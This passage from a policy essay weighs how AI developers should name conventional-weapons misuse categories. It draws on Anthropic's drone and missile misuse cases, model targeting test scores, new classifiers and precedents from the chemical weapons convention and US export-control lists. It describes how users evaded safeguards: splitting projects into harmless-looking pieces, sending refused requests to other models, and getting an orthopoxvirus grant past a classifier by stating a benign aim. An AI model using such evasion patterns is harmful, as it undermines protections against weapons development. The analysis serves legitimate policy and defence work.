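The comparison with Kimi K3 may be more useful to a policymaker than any single score, because it partly makes up for the lack of an uplift measure. A refusal from Anthropic achieves little if the attacker can download another model that does nearly as well. Kimi K3 scored 83 per cent at dropping a payload on a still target, so Anthropic has little left to withhold there. At hitting a vehicle moving at road speed, Kimi K3 scored 1.6 per cent and Anthropic's model scored 47. A developer could concentrate its safeguards on tasks where the gap is wide and repeat the comparison whenever a strong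 open model appears. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually.

### What Anthropic did with the evidence

The new policy wording follows the cases closely. The term "fire control" covers the anti-torpedo system, "targeting" covers the air-defence software, and the clause on arming unmanned platforms covers the swarm. Anthropic hasn't publicly linked the wording to these cases, so this is an inference from the two texts. The company had banned the users it caught under the older policy, which prohibited all weapons development. Naming the activities gives customers clearer notice and helps staff decide borderline cases, but it forbids little that the older policy allowed.

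A less visible change may matter more to enforcement. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy let Anthropic restrict or close an account if it learned of a violation, whereas the new one requires only a suspicion. Investigators often can't establish more than a suspicion when the engineering is dual-use.

The most substantial addition is the new set of classifiers, which Anthropic says it built to detect and block traffic related to high-yield explosives and weapons development. The general safeguards had caught many of the Yemeni cell's requests but let others through, and the investigations gave the company real examples of such work by users who conceal its purpose. Anthropic announced the classifiers without accuracy figures. It expects them to be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual-use, but argues that it is better to start with something and improve it than to leave the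 risk unaddressed. The obvious drawback is that the classifiers will sometimes flag the work of legitimate engineers.

A classifier will also struggle with users who divide a project into harmless-looking pieces, as these users did. Eight of the nine accounts in the Russian drone case had been used only for ordinary freelance work, which shows how little a single exchange may reveal. In its discussion of biological misuse, Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields. For biology, it wants information about the account and the institution behind it, and enough retained data to spot a pattern. The same reasoning applies to drone software.

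On 21 August, Anthropic advertised for a conventional weapons specialist who would be responsible for keeping all this up to date. The specialist needs practical expertise in weapons systems, gained for example at a military research laboratory or a weapons company, and must be able to analyse such systems using only open sources. A policy writer without this expertise could hardly do the work well.

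Conventional weapons now have rules, tests, detectors and a specialist post at Anthropic, and so count as a named category. They still lack a threshold that would force a decision about the next model. Judging by Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, neither the thresholds in its safety framework nor the assessments in a separate compliance framework cover conventional weapons. If the next model hits the vehicle on 60 per cent of launches, these documents don't commit Anthropic to any response.

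### The case for following the evidence

The main attraction of this view is that a developer works on misuse people are actually attempting. Staff can imagine hundreds of alarming uses for a model, most of which will never occur to anyone able to carry them out. A real case removes some of that guesswork and includes details that a threat model written in advance would probably miss, such as how useful it is to a weapons maker to have a model repeatedly criticise a 200-page proposal.

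Developers may also see a project much earlier than anyone else. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. By then the weapon exists, and someone has often used it. The Russian team's drones were still software and circuit boards when Anthropic intervened.

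The process can also be quick. The Russian team began its project in mid-May 2026, and by 8 October Anthropic had published a policy that mentions arming drones. Few treaties or official control lists could change in under five months. The company can move this quickly partly because it answers only to itself, which is also a reason to want its evidence made public. An outsider who has read the cases and the test design can at least argue that the company drew the wrong conclusion from them.

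### The limits of one company's view

A developer sees misuse only on its own platform. The Chinese user with the air-defence software also connected it to a model on an internal network that Anthropic couldn't see. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that work offline. In one of the biology cases, a platform serving researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. If a developer bans an account, the project may continue where the developer can't see it.

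Even on its own platform, a developer mostly finds what it looks for. Anthropic discovered all four weapons-development projects through internal investigations into suspected weapons work. None of its six weapons cases concerned attacks on satellites, but the absence of such cases is weak evidence unless someone searched for them competently. In a hypothetical example, if ten groups were using a model to plan such attacks and investigators had an independent one in ten chance of catching each group, they would catch nobody about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

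Companies could help with the first problem by sharing their findings. Anthropic passed information to other developers when it found the same people on their platforms. Companies already disclose other kinds of misuse fairly often. Anthropic mentions a Microsoft report from July 2026 on an attack through hotel networks, and a Google tracker of attempts to copy the abilities of AI models. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of potential misuse for biological weapons on its own platform. If several developers published cases on conventional weapons in a comparable form, they could see whether a pattern was confined to one company's customers.

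To address the second problem, developers need to record their searches as well as what they find. "We searched three months of traffic for counter-satellite work and found nothing" is useful evidence, even if incomplete, but an absence of cases with no record of a search is not. Anthropic has done something similar in biology, where it reviewed a month of use linked to the institutions of hostile states and counted about 35 separate research projects, most of them normal civilian work.

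### Is it only student work?

Some critics doubt that the software in these cases deserves so much attention. The security writer Schneier (2026) quoted the Yemeni case in *Using AI for Weapons Development* and told readers to expect more like it, because AI spreads expertise and capability to more people. In a comment on the post, Clive Robinson disagreed, writing that using a phone as the guidance system for a drone or rocket is a group project for second-year undergraduates. University rocket clubs build similar systems on cheap computers, and plenty of open-source code is available.

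Robinson is probably right about the simplest part of the Yemeni project, fitting an existing open-source autopilot to a phone-class computer. If that were all Claude had done, a dedicated category would be hard to justify on grounds of uplift. But the cell also wanted a rocket that could home in on its target in the last phase of flight, and it was working on much larger missiles. Student rocketry is a weaker comparison for both.

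Work that students can do may still be hard for a particular armed group to get done. The cell needed skilled people who were willing to help, and Claude filled several of those roles at once. That is uplift in labour even if no single step required rare knowledge. It would be greatest for groups with money and hardware but few engineers, and small for a national weapons laboratory.

The drone tests could settle part of this argument but haven't yet, because Anthropic published no human score for them. It did compare its photograph results with those of skilled players of a geography game. The poor results of Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 show that hitting a moving vehicle is hard for some models, but not that it would be hard for a few engineering students with a weekend to spend on it. A developer could give such students the same brief and the same 12 launches, and let only some of them use a model.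 This experiment would be fairly cheap, and the developer would learn far more about uplift from it than from another round of scores for models alone.

### Waiting for the first harm

The most serious objection to this view is that it lets the first attackers through. If a category requires proof of misuse, somebody has to misuse the model before the developer builds the detector. In the Yemeni case, the gap lasted long enough for a test launch. The listing lag, the time between the first credible sign of a danger and the rule or safeguard that names it, also depends on where one starts counting. It was a matter of months if counted from the start of the Russian project, but much longer if counted from when people were already fitting grenades to consumer drones, well before anyone asked Claude for help.

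Measured ability is supposed to close this gap, and in biology Anthropic has used it that way. Tests showed clearly that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the company aimed its safeguards mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its recent models. As a precaution, it launched Claude Fable 5 and others with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology, without proof that anyone had used a model to make a weapon.

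Evidence still decided the matter, but the burden of proof had shifted to showing that the danger was absent. Anthropic acted because its tests could no longer rule the danger out, much as OpenAI did when Astra approached its Critical threshold. A developer that adopts this rule can act before anyone is harmed, but it has to run the tests before the danger arrives and treat an unclear result as a reason to act.

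Later events offer some support for this approach. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The Next Web reported that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. A rule requiring proof of hostile intent would have given Anthropic no basis for blocking the requests. Another researcher, working on bird flu, could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because safeguards blocked the work on stronger models. Anthropic estimates that those two models provided mostly clerical help.

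The precaution also had limits. In about an hour, another user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. By design, they also left work on toxins largely unhindered. Anthropic now thinks it can safely provide its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

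Conventional weapons justify less precaution than pathogens do. A pathogen that spreads between people could kill millions, so even a small probability that a model would help create one can justify blocking a good deal of legitimate biology. The same probability of helping to create a weapon that might kill 50 people can't justify equal restrictions on robotics, navigation and control engineering. A developer could reasonably require stronger evidence before restricting drone software, but order a test or search its own records on weaker evidence.

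Developers must still choose what to test. Anthropic published its drone tests together with its misuse cases, when real users had already shown where to look. Its researchers mention space and undersea warfare as other fields where better algorithms could be valuable, and describe tests that give early warning as crucial future work, but Anthropic published no results for either field. Someone has to decide whether to build a test for counter-satellite work before any results exist, and neither observed misuse nor measured ability can provide the grounds for that decision.

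## The view that general bans work better than named technologies

A developer that relies on a general ban doesn't have to predict which technology will matter next. If its rules forbid customers from developing weapons, they already cover counter-satellite systems and will cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. On this view, a developer should write broad rules about purposes and effects, and not add a category each time a new technology attracts attention.

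The main argument is that a ban on a purpose cannot go out of date, because people will still want to kill or to wreck power stations when weapons change. A list of technologies needs constant updating, and even a good list can weaken the rule it is meant to support. A customer whose laser project isn't on the list can argue that the developer meant to allow it, and a hurried reviewer may agree. A published list also shows attackers which subjects the developer watches most closely.

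Governments have written weapons agreements in both styles for half a century, so developers can look at how each has worked.

### Bans written around a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no list of agents. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that peaceful purposes don't justify. Diplomats drafted it before gene editing existed or anyone could order DNA from a supplier, but its wording covers weapons made with either. Members have confirmed this at later review conferences and haven't had to amend the text as biology has advanced.

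The convention's history also shows that a good definition achieves little by itself. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a very large biological weapons programme in secret. The wording clearly banned the programme, but the convention has no inspectors who might have found it. Negotiators later worked for years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to facilities, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

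The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, combines a general ban based on purpose with lists of specific chemicals. Kelle, who used to work for the convention's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains how the two fit together in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion. The condition about types and quantities is useful because inspectors can check it against stock records, so they rely less on judging the owner's intentions. For example, a company that claims to study antidotes would have to explain why it holds enough nerve agent for an army.

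The lists, called schedules, tell members what they must declare and inspectors what to check. They don't mark the limits of the ban. There are three, and Schedule 1 carries the strictest duties. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* and *Guide to Schedules* (2018) set out what members have to take into account before adding a chemical to it:

- whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon;
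- whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the convention, because it closely resembles a listed chemical, because it is toxic enough and has the other properties needed for a weapon, or because it is the precursor for the last stage of making a listed chemical;
- whether it has little or no use for permitted purposes.

Unlike OpenAI's five criteria, these set no minimum number of deaths, and a chemical's resemblance to something already on the list counts in favour of adding it. A developer that borrowed the last criterion, and so named only technologies with little or no civilian use, would name very few. Chemicals with substantial peaceful uses go on Schedule 2 or 3, where the duties are lighter, or on no schedule at all. Chlorine, which OPCW investigators have linked to several attacks in Syria, is on no schedule because water companies and manufacturers use it in huge quantities. Most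 drone software also has substantial civilian uses.

### The Novichok agents

The Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists began to develop in the 1970s. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but didn't try to have them listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and didn't want to publicise a new class of weapon. The original schedules therefore left the Novichoks out. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the Novichoks in 2011 but had no information that could verify published accounts.

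On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Britain, and his daughter were poisoned with Novichok in Salisbury. At the end of June, Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing Novichok, and she died just over a week later. Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, and Russia denied it.

Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules in April 2018. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of Novichoks, and in November Russia submitted a package of five proposals. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the joint proposal in January 2019. It rejected the Russian package in February, largely because one of the five proposals did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the decision on the joint proposal, which sent both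 the joint proposal and the Russian package to the annual conference of all members. In September Russia dropped the disputed proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the conference approved the joint proposal and the rest of the Russian package by consensus.

The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the formal notice to members, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). This was about 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning, nine years after the scientific advisers' first look, and even longer after Western intelligence services learned of the programme.

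During this lag, it was still illegal to use a Novichok to hurt anyone. Costanzi and Koblentz stress that the general-purpose criterion had covered these agents all along. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats over the Salisbury attack before the schedules changed. The table shows what changed for the Salisbury agent when its family was added to Schedule 1.

| Activity | Before 7 June 2020 | From 7 June 2020 |
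|---|---|---|
| Using the agent to harm people | Banned | Banned |
| Making or keeping it as a weapon | Banned | Banned |
| Making it for a permitted purpose, such as research on protection | No specific duty to report | Declaration of the facility, with OPCW inspections |
| Planning such work for the coming year | No specific duty to report | Annual declaration in advance |
| Sending it to another member state for a permitted purpose | No specific duty to report | Notice to the OPCW and a declaration |

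Listing chemicals made checks routine. Under the general ban alone, somebody has to suspect that a laboratory is making a weapon before anyone checks it. Once a chemical is on Schedule 1, members have to report facilities that work with it even without suspicion, though laboratories that make very small amounts for research or medicine are exempt. An inspector who finds undeclared work can record it and ask for an explanation without proving that anyone meant harm.

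The OPCW's chemists also benefited. The organisation's scientific advisers had recommended adding data on the new agents to its reference database so that laboratories would recognise them in a sample, and it has since added validated data on several of the newly listed chemicals.

These benefits came late, and the delay meant that evidence could be lost. Members didn't have to report past work until 7 June 2020, and even then they didn't have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Russia would not have to declare the site if it was gone by June 2020. A developer that deletes customers' conversations after a fixed period can lose evidence in a similar way. If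 it builds a detector two years after the first warning, it can't search the conversations it has already deleted.

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW analysis found another Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". The general ban still applied, and in October 2021 Britain and 44 other members used the convention's procedures to demand answers from Russia. Russia replied with lengthy documents that didn't address the questions, and neither the list nor the general ban could force it to answer them.

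The analysis in the Navalny case showed how a list can help with things that aren't on it, even though the case is often a good argument against lists. The OPCW could describe the new, unlisted agent by its resemblance to chemicals that had just been added to Schedule 1. A developer hopes for something similar when it trains a classifier on known cases to help it recognize new ones.

How well a list works depends on how broad its entries are. By one estimate that Kelle cites, the two chemical families in the joint proposal cover about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, not counting some further variations. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven. Critics of the broad version objected that it probably included chemicals of fairly low toxicity. Costanzi and Koblentz thought another new entry, which names a single chemical, was too narrow and wanted to extend it to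 the whole family. A developer that names "drone swarms" faces the same choice between a narrow definition that is easy to avoid and a broad one that includes a great deal of harmless work.

### Agreements that name a weapon

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned them by name before anyone had used them widely in war, though a Chinese manufacturer was already advertising a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes. International law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether deliberate blinding broke that rule until the protocol settled the question for its members.

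The protocol defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Article 1 prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Article 3 excludes blindness caused as a side effect of using lasers lawfully, for example against an enemy's optical equipment. The ban also doesn't cover lasers that burn through drones or temporarily dazzle people. Most directed-energy weapons that armies are now developing are therefore lawful under the protocol, including high-power microwaves, which aren't lasers. The narrow wording probably made agreement possible, because military powers could give up one cruel use of lasers and keep the rest of the technology.

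The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2022 on anti-satellite missiles is narrower still. It calls on states to commit not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from the Earth's surface against satellites. It isn't legally binding and doesn't address use in war. A state could jam satellites, blind them with lasers or damage them with another spacecraft without breaking the commitment.

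Even so, the resolution gave states a specific pledge to make. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already required them to have due regard for each other's interests, but China, the United States, India and Russia had all destroyed satellites of their own with missiles. The worst of these events left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. By late 2023 more than 30 states had pledged not to conduct such tests, but China, Russia and India, three of the four countries whose actions had prompted the pledge, had not.

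In the talks on autonomous weapons, governments have not been able to agree on a definition or on whether they want a new rule. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, including one on blinding lasers. Each new protocol needs consensus, so any of the 128 member countries can block it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on governments to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026.

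The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a large majority in favour of binding rules. But when the conference ended on Saturday 21 November, governments had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and had made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

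Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account from the advocacy group Lex International, traces how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". Supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. The text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two o'clock on Saturday morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone an hour and a half later.

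Supporters of general bans can reply that existing law still covered autonomous weapons during these talks. The rule against attacking civilians applies to a machine that selects its own targets as much as to a rifle. One draft at the conference would have limited the new agreement mainly to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules "where necessary". But a government that wants few limits on its weapons could welcome this argument too, because it can affirm a broad rule and still dispute what the rule requires of a particular weapon. A developer under commercial pressure could likewise affirm its own general ban and dispute what the ban requires of a particular technology.

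Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade because dozens of governments with opposed interests have to agree. A company can change its usage policy without anyone else's consent, so slow treaty talks are poor evidence that a company would be slow to adopt named categories. The laser protocol is a more useful precedent for developers because it shows that naming a technology can settle a disagreement about what a general rule forbids.

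### Reviewing each new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, shows how general rules can apply to a technology without naming it first. When a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare, it must determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This review is required even if nobody has listed the weapon or been hurt by it.

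This obligation deals with the main weakness of a general ban, which is that officials may never ask whether the ban covers a new case. But each state reviews its own weapons, and a government that badly wants a weapon is unlikely to conclude that it is banned. The protocol also doesn't require states to publish the results, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

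A developer could adopt a similar obligation. A named person would write a short review whenever staff notice a new weapons technology or a new model becomes much better at a relevant kind of engineering. That person would assess whether the general ban covers harmful uses of the technology, whether reviewers would recognise such a use, and whether existing detectors would flag it. A developer is somewhat better placed than a state to do this, because it is reviewing what its customers might do and has less reason to want those uses allowed. It still has a commercial reason to avoid restrictions, so publishing at least a summary of the reviews would help.

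### What the ban leaves to reviewers and classifiers

A general ban gives a developer the authority to act. Anthropic's older weapons clause was broad enough to cover everything the Yemeni cell did, but the safeguards still missed some of the cell's requests. The Biological Weapons Convention had a similar problem, since it banned the Soviet programme but provided no good way to find it.

Kelle describes a similar difficulty with chemicals. A chemist can compare a molecule with the schedules and tell whether it is listed, but many of the people who apply the convention are not chemists, and they tend to prefer lists. Researchers have proposed software that would do the comparison for them. A reviewer at an AI company may have the same difficulty when a customer asks for code that keeps a moving object in the centre of a camera image, which could be used to film wildlife or to guide a weapon.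 The rule "Do not develop weapons" does not help a reviewer who can't tell which details suggest a weapon.

Classifiers need even more detail. Developers usually train them on examples, and a classifier trained on many requests about explosives may have learned little about satellites. Vague instructions can also make it flag too much. If its training examples about weapons don't include harmless requests from the same field, it may block model rocketry, history essays and computer game design.

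Supporters of general bans accept all this but deny that a new category is the answer. A developer can keep its ban as it is and add guidance with examples of forbidden and permitted requests in each field. Such guidance might borrow from the condition about types and quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that reviewers ask whether the details of a request fit the customer's stated purpose. A farmer needs drones that keep a safe distance from people, so a request for drones that dive at people doesn't fit a farming purpose.

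The convention's members have used guidance this way. In December 2021 they voted to declare that spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the convention's exception for law enforcement. They clarified how the general ban applies to one disputed use without changing the schedules. Export law similarly backs up its lists with catch-all controls on unlisted goods.

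Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also shows how developers could turn guidance into a classifier. The researchers wrote rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block, had a model generate examples from those rules, and trained classifiers on the examples. A developer could in principle extend such a classifier to a new field by adding a few pages of rules and retraining it. The researchers tested the method mainly on chemical weapons, a subject with well-established expertise. It might work less well in a field where nobody on the staff can tell whether the generated examples are realistic.

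Another advantage of guidance is that a developer can keep it private. The Western governments that said nothing about the Novichoks in the 1990s feared that listing them publicly would spread knowledge of them. A developer that suspects a new way of misusing its models can alert its reviewers immediately without publicising the method, as a new clause in the usage policy would. But if the guidance is secret, legitimate engineers can't check what they may ask, and outsiders can't criticise the rules.

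The best argument for a named category is that it can require checks even when nobody suspects misuse. Schedule 1 requires members to report every year, whether or not there has been an incident. Guidance for reviewers helps them judge requests that have already attracted attention, but it usually doesn't require anyone to test whether the next model can do the work of a skilled weapons engineer. A developer could add such a test and assign someone to keep the guidance current without changing its usage policy. But the technology would then have its own rules, tests and responsible staff, which would make it a named category even if the developer didn't call it one.

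The dispute is therefore partly about how much a developer should build before it has evidence that guidance is inadequate. A small test can provide some of that evidence. Suppose a specialist writes 200 requests that someone planning a drone swarm attack might send, and the general weapons classifier catches 40 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent of similar requests about explosives. The margin of error on the lower figure is about seven percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The developer could then add examples to its guidance, retrain the classifier and test it on new requests, including ordinary ones from farmers and film crews to check for false alarms. If the classifier now catches 85 per cent of the attack requests without many more false alarms, better guidance has largely solved the detection problem. If it still catches only half, drone swarms probably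 need their own detector.

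## The view that developers should follow governments' export-control lists

A developer that wants a detector for drone swarms must first define a drone swarm. It could write its own definition or borrow one from the US Munitions List, which has an entry for systems that make drones fly as a swarm. Export-control lists like this one name the goods, software and technical information that a company needs a licence to send abroad. If developers followed these lists, a technology would be a named category only while governments listed it.

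No AI developer is known to have adopted this rule, and it is hard to find anyone who recommends it in full. The idea comes from governments, which have been sorting dual-use technology for decades and know things that an AI company can't find out, since its investigators see little beyond their own customers. In the US, Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (reproduced by FindLaw) requires officials to use classified intelligence and the results of foreign investment reviews when they decide which new technologies to control. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has a unit for this work. According to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, it combines intelligence with global trade data to assess how mature a technology is and whether foreign suppliers can provide it.

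A government also has a better claim than a company to decide what people may do. Legislators authorise the lists, officials often take public comments on changes, and an exporter can ask for a ruling and appeal it. An AI company that turns away a robotics firm can justify the refusal only by its own policy team's judgement. If every developer used the same list, customers would also find it harder to shop around for the loosest rules.

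Section 1758 also provides for a technical advisory committee that looks five or ten years ahead. At least half its members should hold security clearances so that they can discuss secret intelligence. But the government hasn't always had enough experts of its own. *Blueprint for Action* (2021), from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, urged the Commerce Department to find research centres that already understood the technologies it was thinking of controlling, and to consult outside experts on every new rule. A large AI company may know more about machine learning than the government does, but much less about missiles.

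### How an item gets onto a list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, Russia, India and nearly all of the European Union, but not China. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* traces the group to COCOM, through which Western countries restricted trade with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Each year members propose changes to the lists, technical experts negotiate the wording, and a plenary meeting in December adopts those that no member opposes. The lists have legal force in a member country only after it writes them into its own law.

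Wassenaar members first consider a dual-use item's military importance. They then consider whether countries outside the group can supply the item, whether members could control its export in practice, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. OpenAI's measurability criterion requires a test of what an AI model can do, which is much harder to produce than a description of a machine.

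The United States has two main export-control lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and other military items, while the Commerce Control List covers most dual-use items that need a licence. Under *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a new article belongs on the Munitions List if it gives a "critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. Officials decide case by case, considering what the article does, how well it performs, and how other countries control it. Its intended use after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in whether the rules apply, whereas a general ban depends on purpose.

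The State Department can put an article that isn't on the US Munitions List in Category XXI, a holding category, until it amends the proper entry. Developers have nothing quite like this. An article in Category XXI already needs a licence, whereas a hazard in one of OpenAI's Research Categories has no thresholds while it remains there.

Officials also take things off the list. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an interim rule published in January, removed some anti-jamming antennas because they no longer gave a critical advantage and civilian users needed them to protect satellite navigation. It also added exoskeletons under development for the US military. The final rule that August, which has the same title (Department of State, 2025), removed lead-free birdshot.

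The January rule also added several nerve agents, including the Novichoks, to the Munitions List to match Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The change took effect on 15 September 2025, more than five years after the convention listed the agents. The delay probably made little legal difference, since the list had long covered unlisted chemical agents adapted for war. But a developer that waited for the specific entries before training a classifier would have started more than five years late.

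Section 1758 deals with technologies that are on neither list. The president must run a regular process across government departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials have to take three factors into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology;
- what controls might do to its development in the United States;
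- how effectively controls would limit its spread abroad.

The process includes a period for public comment, but the Commerce Department can impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence. The secretary of state must also propose that the relevant international export-control group list each technology. If the group hasn't done so within three years, US officials decide whether national security justifies keeping the control without the group.

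Developers could benefit from copying the three factors, which cover both whether a control would work and what its drawbacks would be. OpenAI's "net new" criterion compares a model with older tools but not with a rival's current model. Anthropic's comparison of its own models with Kimi K3 is much closer to the first factor.

### Swarms, spacecraft and beams on the Munitions List

All three technologies that lack a category at Anthropic and OpenAI appear in some form on the Munitions List. The table summarises the entries in the eCFR as of July 2026.

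| Technology | What the list covers | How the entry is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | Flight control and vehicle management systems for drones that interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time or, if armed, coordinate targeting | Aircraft only, though another entry covers underwater vehicles that sense and engage targets together |
| Counter-satellite systems | Spacecraft that attack other spacecraft, and many that can inspect, grapple or dock with one | Spacecraft only; missiles and jammers on the ground fall under other categories |
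| Directed energy | Lasers, particle beams and high-power radio-frequency systems that disable or destroy a target, deny access to an area, kill or blind | No sound weapons, and no effects that are incidental or accidental |

The spacecraft entries are more useful than a simple ban on anti-satellite weapons. A satellite that can grapple another one might repair it or wreck it, and the list controls that ability even without evidence of hostile intent. But the list groups items by type, so a developer would have to assemble its counter-satellite category from the entries for spacecraft, missiles, military electronics and directed energy.

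If a developer read the swarm entry literally, it would cover the control system for the farming contractor's eight drones, because the condition about weapons applies only to the entry's final clause. A lawyer might argue that drones closing a gap over a field are not adapting to the "operational/threat environment", but a reviewer with a few minutes for each case would struggle to decide whether that was right. The contractor's peaceful purpose wouldn't be enough to exempt the system.

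The government can tolerate such a broad entry because it rarely affects anyone who isn't exporting. The contractor can fly the drones over a field in Kansas without an export licence. Even when a listed item is shipped abroad, an official reviews the case and can approve it. A developer that put the same definition into a blocking classifier would refuse domestic work that US law permits, and it would have no licensing officer to make exceptions. It would need a vetted access programme to make them.

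The State Department has itself struggled to distinguish between types of drones. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) was part of a move to a "positive list" of specific items, in place of vague entries for anything designed for military use. The department asked exporters to suggest criteria for moving some military drones to the Commerce list, but it found none of the suggestions acceptable and concluded that nobody could usefully separate critical military drones from the rest. One exporter also worried that the undefined word "armed" might cover aircraft with water cannons or paintball guns, but the department left it undefined after checking three dictionaries.

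The Commerce Department considered swarming in November 2018, when it asked for comments on how to identify emerging technologies under the new law. Its notice suggested looking for possible uses in conventional weapons, intelligence collection, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism (Federal Register, 2018). The trade journal WorldECR (2018) printed the notice's list of 14 fields, which included microprocessors and hypersonics. Swarming technology was listed under robotics, along with very small drones and self-assembling robots.

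The notice imposed no controls, and Commerce doesn't appear to have followed it with a separate control on swarming. This is partly because Section 1758 excludes anything already on the Munitions List, which had an entry for swarming drones before the notice appeared. Commerce could still have controlled the rest of the field, such as coordination software for ground robots, but that software is closer to ordinary civilian engineering and harder to define. Eight years on, there is a fairly broad military entry for aircraft but no obvious counterpart for general-purpose swarm software, the kind people are most likely to request from an AI model.

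In 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule that made drones easier to export. The bureau said the rule served the president's aim of facilitating exports and would help the defence industry. That may be good trade policy, but it has no bearing on whether a model should help a stranger arm a drone. A developer that automatically followed the export-control lists would relax its safeguards because a government wanted to increase drone exports.

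### A temporary control on image software

Governments can list software quickly if they accept that the listing may be temporary. On 6 January 2020, the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. The requirement took effect at once. The department used a temporary classification that it had created in 2012 for items on no other list. Such a control lapses after a year unless the department renews it, which it can ordinarily do twice while the government asks other countries to adopt the same control.

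The definition covered only software that let users do all four of these things: mark examples of an object through a graphical interface, adjust the examples for scale, colour and rotation, train a particular type of network on them, and then find the same object by matching its rotational pattern. This narrow wording left most of the mapping industry unaffected, but it tied the rule to a single design in a fast-moving field. A general-purpose model that can find vehicles in a photograph without this training would not be covered.

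Commerce renewed the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022. The State Department also extends temporary measures. In December 2023 it temporarily changed the Munitions List to keep control of American parts used in the KF-21, a South Korean fighter jet. It extended the change in November 2024 and replaced it with a permanent rule only in September 2025, about 21 months after the temporary change began.

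An expiry date is still worth copying. A developer could open a temporary category for swarm software for six months, provided that specialists run a stated set of tests before it expires. Someone would then have to make the category permanent, renew it once with reasons, or let it lapse. OpenAI's Research Categories have no such deadline. To avoid the mistake in the image rule, the developer would have to describe what the software can do and leave out how it does it.

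### The "intrusion software" control

The encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that in December 2013 the arrangement's members added internet surveillance systems and "intrusion software" to their dual-use list. They had a good reason, because companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. Several European countries wanted to restrict the trade.

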